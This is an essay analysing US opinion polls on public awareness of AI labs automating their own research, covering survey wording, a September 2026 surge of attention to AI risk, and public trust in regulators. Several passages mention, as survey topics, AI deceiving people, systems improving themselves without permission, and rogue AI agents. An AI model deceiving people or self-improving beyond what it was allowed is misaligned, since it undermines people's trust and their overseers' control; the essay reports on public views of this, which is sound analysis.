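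- In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated survey, 44% expected AI to be better than professionals at creating software within a decade. The question did not cover who already uses it for that.

A pollster could easily adapt Napolitan's question. Before explaining anything, they could ask people how much they have heard about AI companies using AI to develop new AI, and then ask those who have heard of it what they know.

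### Worry without knowledge

People can worry about AI without knowing much about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 19% said they knew hardly anything about AI. Of that group, 70% were very or somewhat concerned about it, compared with 79% of those who said they knew a great deal. Widespread concern is therefore poor evidence that people have followed what AI labs do.

Self-assessment is an unreliable measure of knowledge. In March 2025, 67% of adults told CBS News (2025) that they had a good understanding of what AI is. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-question test about what AI can already do, and 24% got at least 12 answers right. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people. Respondents who claimed advanced knowledge of AI tended to hold similar views to low scorers, so some may have known less than they thought.

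High scorers on the test were also more worried about self-improvement. 69% of them considered systems improving without permission a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. Learning more about AI may make people more cautious, but high scorers were also older and more educated, and some test questions were about alarming behaviour that worried people may have already read about.

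Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. If pollsters had asked what share of Anthropic's research Claude does, about half of adults would not have heard of the product.

### Testing the explanations

Lack of personal contact is the best-supported explanation for low awareness. Data centres are a useful comparison because they are a part of the AI industry that people can see. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of these, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys, while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. Common Dreams (2026) reported that data centres had come to dominate the election season. The agents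 that AI laboratories use also run in data centres, but their effect on electricity bills is less obvious.

But people can hold opinions about dangers they have never experienced. Some told Quinnipiac that they feared for human survival. Films help people imagine such dangers. A truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll mentioned *Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. No equally famous film has helped people picture automated machine-learning experiments.

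People may also be less likely to bring up AI research automation because it has no identifiable victim. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud, so they chose what to bring up without a list of options. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation. It is much harder to picture who suffers when a model helps design its successor than to picture someone losing a job or falling for a fake video. However, lack of regulation has no obvious victim either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

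Technical vocabulary seems to matter less, at least in polls. Pollsters can avoid the off-putting phrase "recursive self-improvement" by describing AI that designs better AI in ordinary words, as Bryson Gillette did. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 18% were unsure about the statement that included self-replication and self-improvement, slightly more than the 14% who were unsure about one on shutting systems down. Jargon may still discourage people from reading news stories about laboratories, but none of these polls tested that.

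The lack of polling explains why there are no data on public awareness, but not why people would be unaware. A poll could find that most Americans know AI does much of the work at leading laboratories, or that almost none do. The lack of polls may indirectly reduce awareness a little, since a published poll can become news.

### The surge of attention in September 2026

The remaining explanation is that there was little news coverage, which events in September 2026 partly test. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Leaders of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic also published their figures on automated research, and OpenAI began publishing its list of incidents involving agents.

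The available comparisons don't show that worry about AI rose that month, as it should have if people had worried little because they had heard little about AI's dangers. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked about the pace of AI in March, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll in May.

| Question | Before September 2026 | Late September 2026 |
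|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% |
| AI is moving too fast (various pollsters) | 57% in March; 71% in May | 64% |

The first row is the better comparison because the same pollster asked about the same thing both times. Its two-point change is within the margin of error. The second row compares answers to different questions. Blue Rose recorded 15% of respondents as not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers about pace. Among Blue Rose respondents who gave an opinion, 67% said AI was moving too fast (57 / 85), about the same as AP-NORC's result six months later.

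Concern had grown earlier and more gradually, so most of the worry in the September polls probably existed before the surge. The share expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

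The surge may have changed opinions that these questions don't cover. Quinnipiac's release contains no earlier figure for concern about human survival, so that concern could have grown a lot. The surge could also have changed how much the issue matters to people. In Jain's poll in early summer, only 6% of voters placed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not place AI in their top two. Asking voters for their top issues again in October would have been a better test of the surge's effect than asking again whether they worry.

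News coverage seems to have influenced pollsters. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The approaching midterm elections may also have encouraged pollsters to ask about AI, so their interest can't be attributed entirely to the resignation and the leaders' warnings. The published September results cover harm, pace, trust and regulation, but not laboratories' own use of AI, although laboratories had released detailed figures on their automated research that month.

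### Why answers about unfamiliar matters are unstable

People who have never considered a subject will usually still answer a question about it. They form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and much of that comes from the question itself. The same person could therefore give opposite answers to two questions that describe the same work. Asked whether AI companies should be allowed to use AI to speed up their research, a respondent might think of medical discoveries and say yes. That respondent might say no to letting companies have AI build more powerful AI, because theYes-or-no question brings to mind losing control.

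The answer options also affect poll results. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures.

However, voters seem to rank the options in a fairly stable order, even though support for a ban taken alone can look like either a large majority or a small minority. They preferred mandatory safety measures to both the ban (66% to 21%) and no regulation (78% to 8%), and they preferred the ban to no regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) emphasises that voters chose mandatory standards whatever the alternative.

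Annenberg measured stability directly by interviewing 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers didn't help predict the second. Many people therefore changed their answers, even though the overall result barely moved.

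Some of those changes were probably genuine, and some inconsistency is normal in any survey. The correlation for how often people used AI was barely higher, at 0.66, so general opinions about AI are about as stable as people's reports of their own use. Opinions about research automation are likely to be less stable, because fewer people have had reason to form them, but no one seems to have tested this. A pollster could test it by giving two random halves of a sample different neutral descriptions of the same practice and comparing the answers.

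### Whether the public needs to know

A reasonable objection is that the public doesn't need to know how laboratories use AI, provided that regulators do. Airline passengers, for example, rely on an agency to judge engine inspections that they can't judge themselves. The polls suggest that many Americans want a similar arrangement for AI. Besides the 86% who support independent safety standards, 62% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred standards led by the government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. Polls on the details of automated research could also produce answers that change with the wording of the questions, which would be a poor guide for policy.

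The comparison with airlines assumes that a regulator has the information. No law in force makes American developers report how much of their research is done by AI, even in confidence. Passengers also find out when aviation regulators fail, because planes crash in public. If a regulator missed a dangerous acceleration in AI research, outsiders might see no comparable sign until much later.

Delegation also depends on trust, and Americans have little trust in AI companies or in politicians' handling of AI. A survey by Anthropic found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, and 68% of Annenberg's summer respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

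Low trust could be a reason to give regulators more power, to give the public more information, or both. To judge whether regulation is adequate, or press for better, voters need a few basic facts, such as roughly how much of a laboratory's research AI does and whether anyone independent has checked. They don't need to know how the laboratory divides work between its agents. When a company won't supply the basic facts, insiders may be the only people who can. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 69% supported a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies after reading arguments for and against it. The argument in favour was that employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems.
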